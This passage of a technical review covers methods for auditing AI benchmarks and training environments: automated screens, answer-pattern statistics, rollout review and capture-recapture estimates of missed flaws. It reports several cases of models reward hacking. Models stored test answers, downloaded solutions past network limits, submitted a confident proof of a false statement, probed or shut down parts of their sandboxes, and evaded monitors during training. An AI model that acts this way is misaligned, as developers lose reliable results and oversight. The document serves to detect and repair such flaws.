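*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a more general screen called Auto Benchmark Audit. A language model with access to a task's files looks for problems in the instructions, the environment and the grading, and must cite evidence for each finding and rate its severity. The researchers ran the screen with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems ranged from 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding to 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety.

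These percentages are flag rates. False flags make a flag rate higher than the true prevalence, and missed flaws make it lower:

$$\text{prevalence} = \text{flag rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

In a manual check of 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, 73% were right and another 18% were partly right. With a precision of 73% and a recall of 67%, a flag rate of 25.7% would correspond to a prevalence of 28%. This calculation shows how false alarms and missed problems offset each other, but it isn't a reliable estimate for all 168 benchmarks because the screen's accuracy probably varies between subjects. Reviewing the 8,819 tasks that the screen marked with major problems would take more than 17,600 hours at two hours each.

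The recall figure of 67% comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four routine fixes and divided the rest into 21 separate problems. Their screen exactly matched 14 of them, a recall of 66.7% (95% interval about 45% to 83%). It reported 24 findings on those tasks, so its precision was 58.3%. If partial matches are counted, recall was 81.0% and precision 70.8%.

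The precision is probably an underestimate, because the maintainers' list was incomplete. Wang and colleagues also checked 11 findings on seven tasks outside the list, and 8 were correct. The recall may be an overestimate, because the maintainers had used language models to find many of the flaws, according to *Benchmarks as Software*. Their list therefore probably overrepresents the flaws that language models notice.

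In the maintainers' own workflow, one agent collects the task files, records of past attempts and user complaints, another labels the flaw, and a third runs a known correct solution and challenges the label. A maintainer then makes the final decision. Compared with the final set of repairs, the workflow had a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1%, which corresponds to flagging 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 repaired ones. The workflow had helped select those repairs, so these figures measure agreement with the final list, not independent discovery.

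Two capable coding agents agreed closely on which flaws the tasks had, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though two agents can agree and both be wrong. Cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks had broken because of outside changes, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41. Rerunning the reference solution detects such breakages without relying on a model's judgement, so it is a sensible first screen.

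### What cheap screening costs the reviewers

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler screen called BenchGuard. For each task, a language model compares the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment in a single call. In one scientific task, BenchGuard found that the instructions named a file of heart recordings while the reference solution read a different file. The benchmark's creators confirmed this flaw, which several rounds of human review had missed.

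A better test of recall used 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had independently revised 17 of them, fixing 24 separate problems. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 of the 24, or 54.2%. Five models together matched 20, or 83.3%, because they missed different problems. Running all five on the 50 tasks cost $14.38.

At that rate, screening 10,000 tasks would cost about $2,900, compared with the $2 million estimated earlier for one human review of each task. But the five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates, which would scale to about 77,000 on 10,000 tasks. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to go through 272 findings that did not exactly match the experts' revisions. That is about 13 seconds each, enough time to sort findings but not to investigate most of them.

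Some of the models' findings that the experts had not marked were real problems. For example, all five models noticed that one reference program dropped two samples, a step not mentioned in the instructions. Tu and colleagues therefore describe the share of matched findings as agreement with the experts rather than true precision.

| Screen | Compared with | Recall | Precision or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
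| *Benchmarks as Software* | Final Terminal-Bench repairs, which the screen helped select | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Maintainers' proposed fixes to Terminal-Bench | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Expert revisions of the bioinformatics tasks | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Tu and colleagues, best model | Expert revisions of the bioinformatics tasks | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| Tu and colleagues, five models | Expert revisions of the bioinformatics tasks | 83.3% | Not reported |
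| *ReproBridge*, Codex | Human review of every outcome | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| *ReproBridge*, Claude | Human review of every outcome | 61.5% | 85.7% |

All the matches in the table are exact. On the bioinformatics tasks, the difference between 62.5% and 54.2% is only two problems, so it is weak evidence that one tool is better than the other.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are. The Terminal-Bench workflow flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks and 15 of the other 61, a false-alarm rate of about 25%. In a pool of 10,000 tasks with 390 flawed ones, the same rates would produce about 279 correct flags and 2,363 false ones. Reviewing them would take about 5,300 hours, and precision would fall from 57% to 11%. The fall would be smaller if some of the 15 had flaws that the maintainers did not repair. A team applying a published screen to a cleaner pool should therefore check its false-alarm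 rate as well as its precision.

### Ranking questions by odd patterns of answers

A screen can also work without examining the tasks at all. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used only a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Their method starts from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its average score. If that score captures everything the answers show about the model's ability, the answers must follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

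$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-z_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so models that answer one question correctly should tend to answer the others correctly too. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern, which makes it a good candidate for review.

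One way to measure the pattern is the item-total correlation, the correlation between the results on a question (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the models' total scores. Suppose six models have these total scores:

| | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | Item-total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.93 |
| Question B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.62 |

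Half of the models pass each question, so the pass rate alone would not distinguish them. The negative correlation makes B suspicious.

The other two statistics compare questions with one another. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that an answer is right when a hidden continuous score reaches a threshold, and estimates how strongly two questions' hidden scores are correlated. The researchers average each question's correlations with all the others. The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce. Under the Rasch model, none of the three statistics should be negative except by chance.

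One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models that wrote prices in the question's format.

Truong and colleagues tested the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions with answers from 90 models. Earlier annotators had marked 88 of the questions as invalid. Ranking the questions by any of the three statistics revealed these sooner than ranking them by two simpler measures of disagreement between models. Invalid questions became rarer further down the rankings, and no single statistic identified all of them.

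The researchers then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation, and people with relevant expertise reviewed the top 50 in each. In the paper, the highest precision for any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of the 50. Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), instead gives 84% as the precision across all nine.

A ranked list can have high precision at the top and still have low recall. Even if all of the top 50 GSM8K questions had been among the 88 known to be invalid, reviewing them would have found only 57% of the 88. The expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier annotators had missed, and counting those would lower the maximum to 48%.

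The number of flaws found also depends on what counts as a flaw. The earlier annotators counted only ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. When Truong and colleagues also counted grading errors, about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, and 28 of those had grading errors. OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the same 100 questions and identified invalid ones with 98% precision.

### Whether answer patterns can reveal flawed training tasks

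Truong and colleagues tested their method on benchmark questions with results from 40 to 91 models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because precision rose with the number and variety of models. However, training tasks often have results only from the model being trained and perhaps a few earlier ones. Running 60 models once on each of 10,000 tasks would take 600,000 rollouts, and for long programming tasks those rollouts could cost more than the reviews they save.

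A team could treat checkpoints of one model as separate test takers, since later checkpoints are usually more capable. A task whose pass rate falls while most others rise would stand out. But checkpoints of the same model mostly behave similarly, so 60 of them provide much less information than 60 unrelated models.

Truong and colleagues also looked for different types of flaw, namely ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and graders that rejected correct answers. A false accept may look normal if stronger models are better at exploiting it, because the pass rate then rises with ability, as it does on a sound task. If every checkpoint exploits the flaw, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate. Sound tasks can also look suspicious in a mixed pool, because a task that depends on an unusual skill may correlate negatively with the rest. Comparing tasks only within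 the same subject would reduce that problem.

Public programming tasks have results from many models, but even those results are a weak guide to false accepts. After Rajan removed the three mistaken flags described above, models' advantage on hackable tasks fell from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points. About one in four randomly chosen sets of equally difficult tasks would show an advantage at least that large. The method therefore seems best suited to finding false rejects in tasks that many models have already attempted.

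### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks

To estimate any screen's recall, a team can review a random sample of the tasks that the screen passed.

*Benchmarks as Software* reports a small check in which the researchers ran their workflow on 34 randomly selected tasks from a development version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. The Harbor team reviewed all 34. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12. They also found flaws that the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers. If those were the only three missed tasks, recall was 12/15, or 80%, and 3 of the 20 unflagged tasks were flawed. The reviewers also found two faults in shared grader code that affected 13 tasks. The workflow had flagged some of these for other reasons, so a screen can miss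 a flaw even in a task it flags.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) makes a similar comparison for artificial websites used as training environments. An automated check rated 94.8% of the tasks as feasible, while the researchers' own audit of 240 randomly sampled tasks found 91.7% feasible.

Reviewers should not know which tasks the screen passed, because they might examine those less carefully. *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds scientific training environments from code repositories, describes an audit designed to avoid this. Auditors reviewed a random sample of 600 environments that had passed an automatic check, stratified by discipline, task type and difficulty, without seeing the check's scores, labels or explanations. The sample included at least ten environments from every combination of discipline and task type, so small groups may need lower weights in an overall estimate.

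For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI could draw 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks at random, mix them with flagged ones and have five engineers review each. At two hours per review, the 100 tasks would take 1,000 hours, compared with 2,860 hours for the 286 flagged tasks. If the engineers found 6 broken tasks among the 100, the estimate for all 445 would be about 27:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{249}{249 + 445\times 0.06} = \frac{249}{276} \approx 90\%$$

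The 95% interval for the flaw rate in the sample is about 3% to 12%, or 12 to 56 missed tasks. The true interval is slightly narrower because the sample covers almost a quarter of the 445. The filter's recall would then be 82% to 95%, and the benchmark's prevalence 36% to 42%. If the engineers found no broken tasks, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 13 missed tasks, and recall would be at least 95%.

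These figures assume that five engineers together find every flaw and raise no false alarms. If they miss the same share of flaws in flagged and unflagged tasks, the estimated recall is still correct, but the estimated prevalence is too low. If they miss a larger share in the unflagged tasks, perhaps because those flaws are harder to see, the estimated recall is too high.

Recall is harder to estimate in a large pool with few flaws. In the example at the start of this section, the screen flagged 600 of the 10,000 tasks and left 150 flawed ones among the other 9,400. If reviewers found 3 flawed tasks in a random sample of 200 from the 9,400, the estimate would be 141 missed tasks, but the interval would run from about 48 to 406, so recall could be from 37% to 83%. With 15 flawed tasks in a sample of 1,000, the range would narrow to between 51% and 74%. Those 1,000 reviews would take 2,000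 hours, more than the 1,200 hours spent on all the flagged tasks.

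## Reports from training runs: reviewing the highest-scoring rollouts and related tasks

During training, the model makes thousands of attempts at the tasks, and some exploit flaws that earlier checks missed. Zarov and colleagues, who trained Avalon-M1-Mini at the company General Reasoning, audited their environments before training and the rollouts throughout the run. They first found many types of flaw in rollouts rather than in code review. They do not count the flaws that the earlier audits removed, so their account does not show which method has the higher yield.

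Reviewing rollouts focuses auditors on the tasks that training uses. The 147 environments contained 2,201,439 tasks, but the model trained on only 30,509 of them, or 1.4%. Flaws in the other tasks did no harm in this run, but they could do harm in the next one.

The training procedure also repeated some tasks more than others. It favoured tasks whose rollouts earned different rewards, so a task with a shortcut that only some rollouts used would come up more often than one that every rollout passed. It also favoured environments whose average reward was changing quickly. A newly discovered exploit raises the average reward, so a flawed environment could get more training just as the model learns to exploit it.

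### Four checks in every round

Every one to three days, the team extracted the tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending from each recent rollout, then ran four kinds of checks on these records.

One check tested rules that should hold throughout the run. A rollout should have only one final result, the environment should accept no results after it, and every reward should be a finite number. A program can test these rules without knowing what any task requires.

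Another check measured how many rollouts ended because of errors in the environment or the computing system. Such errors can also produce false rejects, because a failed environment may return a score of zero, which training treats as a real result. Zarov and colleagues warn that these zeros tend to follow particular behaviour, so they bias what the model learns. For example, if thorough testing makes a rollout more likely to hit a time limit, training will discourage thorough testing.

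The team also searched commands and outputs for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files or to download code from hosting sites. They included the environments' feedback to the model in the search, in case it contained parts of the reference answer. A text search can cover every rollout, but it finds only patterns that someone has thought to look for.

For the remaining check, the team looked for large groups of rollouts with identical scores and examined the three highest-scoring rollouts in each environment. It rebuilt each submission from the record of the model's edits and checked what it did.

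Closely reviewing three rollouts in each of 147 environments means 441 reviews per round. That is 4.4% of a round of 10,000 rollouts and 0.44% of a round of 100,000. The team does not report how long these reviews took or how much of the work was automatic. If each took half an hour, the total would be about 220 hours, or three days of work for nine full-time reviewers. At five minutes each, it would be 37 hours.

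### Scores that are too high or too common

In one environment, the model had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The best legitimate score was 289, but one rollout scored 1,247. Its program stored the correct outputs for the public test programs and looked them up instead of compiling anything.

The environment's designers had anticipated this trick, so the grader used altered copies of the test programs. But the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing, and the stored table ignored both, so it matched all 518 altered programs. When the team altered the programs more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues think the complete fix is to write new test programs for every submission.

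Reviewing top scores works well for finding a rare exploit that earns an exceptional reward. In a round of 100,000 rollouts, each environment has an average of about 680. If one of them is hacked, a random sample of three would include it 0.4% of the time, whereas a review of the three highest-scoring rollouts would always include it if it had the highest score.

The WebAssembly environment described earlier needed a different check, for repeated scores. A few good honest rollouts could have kept the program that printed "error" out of the top three, but 53 of the 225 rollouts had exactly the same final score, 28.74, which was that program's score. Honest programs differ in quality and would rarely get identical scores on a scale this fine.

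In another environment, the model had to write graphics software, and 93% of the visible test cases in one category expected the software to report a failure. The three best rollouts each got about 80% of their score from software that always reported failure in that category. They scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest rollout scored 0.37.

Score clusters are less informative when a grader gives only a pass or a fail, because honest rollouts then share the same scores too. In one audit, 19 rollouts on SWE-rebench V2, a public set of programming tasks, had a perfect reward, and 11 of them had relied on material downloaded from the internet. If reviewers had picked three of the 19 at random, they would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the 11, but they could not have used the rewards to decide which ones to pick.

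An outside benchmark can reveal a smaller anomaly. In a cricket-betting environment, the model won 61.8% of its bets, while market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model remembering match results from its earlier training, but they do not give the number of bets. With 1,000 independent bets, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but with 200 it would be only 1.2.

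### What the team repaired

The 305 fixes made during the run covered 114 repositories of environment code. Some repositories appear in several rows of this table.

| Fault | Repositories with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| The environment showed the model the reference answer, grading criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
| Technical failures ended rollouts early | 49 |
| The grader scored repeated submissions again | 48 |
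| The grader gave wrong scores or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The submitted program passed the work to existing software | 15 |
| The model could recover the solution from the environment or the internet | 14 |
| A language model used as a grader failed to give a proper verdict | 11 |
| The submitted program contained stored answers | 2 |

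The figure for repeated submissions counts the environments that adopted a corrected version of shared software. The most common fault was showing the model part of the reference, mostly through feedback, extra data attached to tool results, and error messages. A text search can find these leaks even when no rollout has an unusual score.

Zarov and colleagues do not say which check led to which fix, so the 305 fixes are good evidence that the four checks worked as a group, but not of how much the review of top scores contributed.

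### Faults that related tasks share

Some of these faults affected every task in a family. In SWE-rebench V2, the feedback on every failed submission listed the name and result of each hidden test. A reviewer could have found this fault by reading the feedback from a single failed rollout, and a change to the shared code could remove it from every task.

Other faults affected only part of a family. In the MiMo coding set, released by Xiaomi, 519 of the 2,698 tasks (19%) still had the finished solution in the sandbox. A reviewer who opened one random task would have had an 81% chance of picking one without the fault, and would have needed to open about 14 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with it. In another public set, TMax-15K, 982 tasks lacked reference programs that they needed.

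After finding a flaw, a reviewer needs to know whether it comes from the task family's shared code or from the files of individual tasks. If it comes from individual tasks' files, a script may be able to check the family's other tasks, as in adaptive cluster sampling, and search earlier rollouts for cases where the model has already exploited the flaw. Searching earlier rollouts requires full records, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, recommends keeping.

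Related tasks may have the same weakness but need different tests. In one group of environments in the Avalon-M1 run, the model had to build software from scratch in a specified programming language. The team first noticed a server, supposedly written in Rust, that only started another server written in Python. The isolation meant to prevent this had never worked, and the grader had been running submissions without it.

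Similar shortcuts then turned up elsewhere in the group, including a program that copied an existing library and a compiler that called another compiler. The team began checking how each submission was written and built, but it could not use the same check for every language. For example, Rust has a setting that bans unsafe code, while OCaml does not.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, also traces most reward hacking to defects in task data and grading systems. Some artificially generated tasks required the model to interpret images through an unavailable online service, and the graders could reward plausible made-up answers. Every task that depends on a missing service has the same fault, so checking the service is faster than reviewing the tasks one by one.

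A fault can also lie in the training software, outside any task family. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the system that set its reward. (A chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) The error also affected two other Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that it found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes while developing Mythos Preview. A reviewer of the tasks' instructions and graders would probably have missed such an error, because the tasks could all have been sound.

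### Why repaired tasks need another review

In the Avalon-M1 run, removing one way to exploit a task often led the model to use another. For example, after the team deleted solutions from the code history, the model downloaded them. The team could not always block all internet access because some tasks required installing software, so it wrote rules for what each task could download. However, even approved sources sometimes contained the fix that the model was supposed to write.

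Zarov and colleagues recommend enforcing the property that the task depends on, not just blocking the latest exploit. If a program must be written from scratch, for example, the grader should check how it was written and built. A list of forbidden tricks will miss tricks that nobody has seen yet.

*MiMo-V2.6* used a language model to attack its training environments before training began. The attacker found many exploits that the developers had not seen, and it repeatedly found more after each repair. The developers continued until it could find no successful exploit in any environment, and they still audited rollouts during training in case the model being trained discovered new ones.

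Tasks can still contain exploits after such an attacker finds none. *MiMo-V2.6* describes removing later code changes from every task, yet Zarov and colleagues found finished solutions in 519 tasks of the public release. The release may differ from the version Xiaomi trained on, or the attacker may have missed the solutions. Either way, a team that uses someone else's repaired tasks has reason to check them again.

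Many tasks have more than one exploit. In an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 3,632 successful attacks on 409 tasks, an average of almost nine per hackable task. Some of these attacks used the same method, but others differed enough that blocking one would not block another.

Suppose a task has three separate exploits, and each review has a 70% chance of finding any one that remains. If the reviewers repair everything they find, the chance that all three exploits are gone is:

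$$\left(1-0.3^k\right)^3$$

after *k* reviews. That is 34% after one review, 75% after two and 92% after three. The calculation assumes that each review is independent and that repairs do not create new flaws.

Repairs may also miss known types of flaw. Rajan found wrong solutions that passed the tests for four Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, and version 2.1 of the benchmark fixed none of those tasks.

A stricter grader can also reject correct work. In the Avalon-M1 run, 23 repositories needed fixes because a safeguard had blocked honest submissions or because the model could not see results it should have seen. After a repair, reviewers should therefore test a known correct solution as well as the old exploit, then look at new rollouts.

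### How a model exploited Gaia2's grader

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that a model learned to exploit during training. Gaia2 is a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone, with apps for email, messages, a calendar and other everyday uses. Its grader compares the model's actions with a list of correct ones, using a program to check exact details and a language model to judge free text.

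When an early version of this grader set the rewards, the model exploited it on search tasks. These tasks require only one graded action, a message with the answer, so the result depends heavily on how the language model judge rates that message. The trained model began sending long passages that resembled computer code and contained no useful answer, which the judge mistakenly accepted.

The researchers added a check on message style to every task. In later experiments, this check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The fix covered the whole family of tasks because the fault was in their shared judge, not in any one question. Froger and colleagues do not report how many rollouts used the exploit or how they first noticed it.

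They also tested the grader on 450 hand-labelled rollouts. It agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the rollouts it accepted were correct. But the rollouts came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from a model trained against this grader, so these results are weak evidence of its accuracy on rare inputs that training can make common.

The researchers also altered correct sequences of actions, making some changes that should affect the grader's verdict and some that should not. They note that these tests catch only the behaviour their designers anticipated. Such tests could easily miss the exploit, since few people would think to submit meaningless code as the answer to a question about a calendar.

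### How other developers choose rollouts to review

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, describes how Anthropic tested the models. Anthropic reviewed a sample of behaviour from several stages of training using two analysis tools, Clio and Docent. The card does not give the size of the sample or explain how Anthropic chose the rollouts.

The review found reward hacking and at least one impossible task, which required the model to prove an inequality that is false when all three of its variables are −1. The model worked out that the statement was false but submitted a plausible-looking proof anyway. A sound proof checker would reject every attempt at this task, so a review of only the highest-scoring rollouts would miss it.

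*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand of the model's training transcripts with tools that summarise transcripts in stages. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, and it succeeded in about 0.01%.

If 0.01% of rollouts succeed, a random sample of 441 would have a 4% chance of including a success. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 rollouts. Automatic summaries make it practical to review that many, although a summary may leave out the one command that shows what happened.

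Other developers combine automatic checks with a second review of suspicious rollouts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes fixed rules and language-model judgements that can flag rollouts for further review. For *Occamy-1.0*, the content of every rollout was reviewed, and every flagged rollout was independently reviewed again.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports setting the reward to zero whenever an automated grader confirmed that a rollout had relied on a leaked or outside solution. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, but with about 25,000 rollouts per training step, that could mean up to about 500 per step. The figure also excludes hacks the grader missed.

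Penalising only detected hacks can also teach a model to avoid detection, and Rajan cites studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning. A falling rate of confirmed hacks could therefore mean that the model is hacking less or hiding its hacks better. In 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

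Anthropic paused those environments for several weeks while it built the classifier. Most of its reinforcement learning then resumed, but some high-risk environments had to wait for a manual review. The company selected environments for this review by their risk rather than by the reward of their rollouts.

### Flaws that high scores do not reveal

Some misbehaviour lowers the score. In 25 environments of the Avalon-M1 run, the model probed the platform that ran the tasks, for instance by trying to shut down parts of the sandbox. In one security environment, this happened in 23 of 146 rollouts. Each attempt to shut something down ended the model's own session, so these rollouts were unlikely to be among the three highest-scoring. Error rates and text searches are better ways to find such rollouts.

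A hack can also score higher than an honest wrong answer but lower than a correct one. In a chemistry environment, the model had to propose starting materials for making a target molecule, and the grader compared its proposal with the true starting materials. Submitting the target molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. If enough rollouts give correct answers, this hack never appears among the highest-scoring ones, although training still rewards it more than an honest attempt that fails.

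Reviewing rollouts also cannot reveal an exploit the model has not yet tried. One environment's task was to write a program that could tell valid cryptographic data from invalid data. For each group of examples, the grader multiplied the share of valid items the program accepted by the share of invalid items it rejected. A program that accepted everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guessed at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

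Zarov and colleagues calculated that random guessing would earn about 12,200 points in this environment, eight times as many as a partial but genuine solution. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives both random guessing and constant answers an average score of zero. The team recommends checking that simple strategies like these score about zero, which developers can do before training.

None of these accounts compares the highest-scoring rollouts with a random sample from the same run, so the number of hacks found among the top scores does not show how much better this method is than reviewing rollouts at random. The accounts also do not report reviewer hours, so readers cannot calculate the number of hacks found per hour of review.

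A team could fill the first gap by adding three random rollouts from each environment to every round. This would double close reviews from 441 to 882. After 20 rounds, reviewers would have seen 60 random rollouts from each environment. If all 60 from one environment were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5% on its average rate of hacked rollouts, assuming the reviewers missed nothing.

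Over the same 20 rounds, the random sample would contain 8,820 rollouts from all the environments. To estimate the share of hacked rollouts in the whole run, the team would weight each result by the number of rollouts its environment produced in that round. If the team also recorded how long each review took, it could compare the hacks found per hour by reviewing top-scoring rollouts with those found per hour by random sampling.

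## Estimating unseen flaws from the overlap between reviewers

Capture-recapture methods use the overlap between independent reviewers' findings to estimate how many flaws nobody found. The more two reviewers' findings overlap, the fewer flaws they have probably both missed.

Biologists have long estimated animal populations this way, starting with Johannes Petersen's 1896 work on plaice, a flatfish. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch another group. If half of the second group have marks, they conclude that the first catch took about half of the population.

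*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's use in software to 1972, when Mills proposed planting defects in a program to see how many of them the testers found. In 1973 Basin used two testers instead and treated the first tester's finds as the marked animals. In 1992 Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections, in which several people look for defects in the same document, such as a program's design. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates.

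### The estimate from two reviewers

Suppose that a set of tasks contains *N* flaws and that two reviewers have detectabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. On average, the first finds *n*₁ = *Np*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂ = *Np*₂, and both find the same *m* = *Np*₁*p*₂ flaws. Multiplying the reviewers' totals and dividing by the overlap gives:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{(Np_1)(Np_2)}{Np_1p_2} = N$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The detectabilities cancel out, so the team does not need to know them.

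If the first reviewer finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. The overlap also gives an estimate of each reviewer's detection rate. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 24 flaws, or 50%, and the second found 12 of the first's 30, or 40%.

The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With the same totals, an overlap of two flaws gives 360, an overlap of one gives 720, and an overlap of zero gives no estimate at all. Small overlaps raise the estimate more than large ones lower it, so on average it comes out too high. Chapman's correction reduces this bias:

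$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

In the example, the corrected estimate is 58.6 instead of 60. With an overlap of one flaw, it is 387 instead of 720, and with no overlap it is 774. The correction makes little difference when the overlap is large, and the corrected estimate can be too low when the expected overlap is very small.

### What can distort the overlap

The calculation requires a fixed set of flaws. Suppose a developer repairs 10 of the first reviewer's 30 flaws before the second reviewer starts. The second reviewer finds 40% of the remaining 50 flaws, or 20, and 8 of those are also on the first reviewer's list. The estimate is then 30 × 20 / 8 = 75 instead of 60. Both reviewers should therefore work on the same frozen version of the tasks.

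The reviewers also have to work independently. If the second reviewer reads the first one's notes and copies 9 flaws from them, the reviewers report 30 and 33 flaws, with 21 in common. The estimated total falls to 47, so only 5 flaws seem to remain unfound instead of 18.

Specialisation has the opposite effect. Suppose 30 of the 60 flaws cause false accepts and 30 cause false rejects. One reviewer finds 80% of the false-accept flaws and 20% of the others, and the second reviewer does the reverse. Each finds 30 flaws, but they have fewer than 10 in common, and the estimate is 94.

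The estimate also depends on correctly deciding which reports describe the same flaw. If 3 of the 12 matches are missed, the estimate rises to 80 and 35 flaws seem to remain unfound. If 3 pairs of different flaws are wrongly counted as matches, the estimate falls to 48 and only 9 seem to remain. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers rarely report the same ones. Six unshared false alarms on each list would raise it from 60 to 90.

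### When some flaws are harder to find

Lastly, the calculation treats every flaw as equally easy to find. This assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because no rule about how reviewers work can make it true. Suppose that the tasks contain 50 easy flaws, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 40 easy flaws and 5 hard ones. They have 32 easy flaws in common but only half a hard one, so the estimate is:

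$$\frac{45 \times 45}{32.5} \approx 62$$

The reviewers find 57.5 different flaws on average and miss 42.5, but the overlap between them suggests that only about 5 remain. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, so it implies that each reviewer finds 72% of flaws on average, when the true figure is 45%.

If the two reviewers are equally skilled, the estimate comes out at about:

$$\frac{N}{1+c^2}$$

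Here *c* is the standard deviation of detectability across flaws, divided by its mean. In the example *c*² is 0.605, so the estimate is 100/1.605, or about 62. With more flaws of the same two kinds, the estimate would still be too low by the same proportion, because that proportion depends only on how much detectability varies.

Vander Wiel and Votta proposed in 1993 to sort the flaws into classes of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each. For the easy flaws in the example, this gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is correct. For the hard ones, 5 × 5 / 0.5 is also 50, but 0.5 is the expected overlap, and the actual overlap must be a whole number. About 60% of the time, the reviewers would have no hard flaw in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

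### Models for three or more reviewers

With more reviewers, a team can record the results in a table that has a row for each flaw and a column for each reviewer, with a 1 wherever the reviewer found the flaw. Statisticians have several models for such data, which differ in what they allow to vary. Briand and colleagues consider four of them suitable for inspections:

| Model | What varies | Estimators | What the team must record |
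|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | Maximum likelihood | How many flaws each reviewer found |
| Mt | Reviewers' skill | Maximum likelihood | How many flaws each reviewer found |
| Mt | Reviewers' skill | Chao | How many reviewers found each flaw, and how many flaws each reviewer alone found |
| Mh | Flaws' difficulty | Jackknife, Chao | How many reviewers found each flaw |
| Mth | Both | Chao | How many flaws each reviewer found, and how many reviewers found each flaw |

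(The *t* stands for time, because biologists catch fewer animals on some days than on others, and the *h* stands for heterogeneity.) Maximum likelihood means choosing the total that makes the observed results most probable. For model Mt, this is approximately the value of *N* that solves:

$$1-\frac{D}{N} = \prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{n_i}{N}\right)$$

*D* is the number of different flaws found, and *T* is the number of reviewers. The left side is the share of flaws everyone missed, and the right side is the product of the shares each reviewer missed. With two reviewers, the equation reduces to the Lincoln-Petersen formula.

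Even model Mth does not describe specialists, because it multiplies the reviewer's skill by the flaw's difficulty, so a better reviewer is better at finding every kind of flaw. In 1997 Ebrahimi proposed an extension of Mt for reviewers who collaborate or specialise.

### The jackknife

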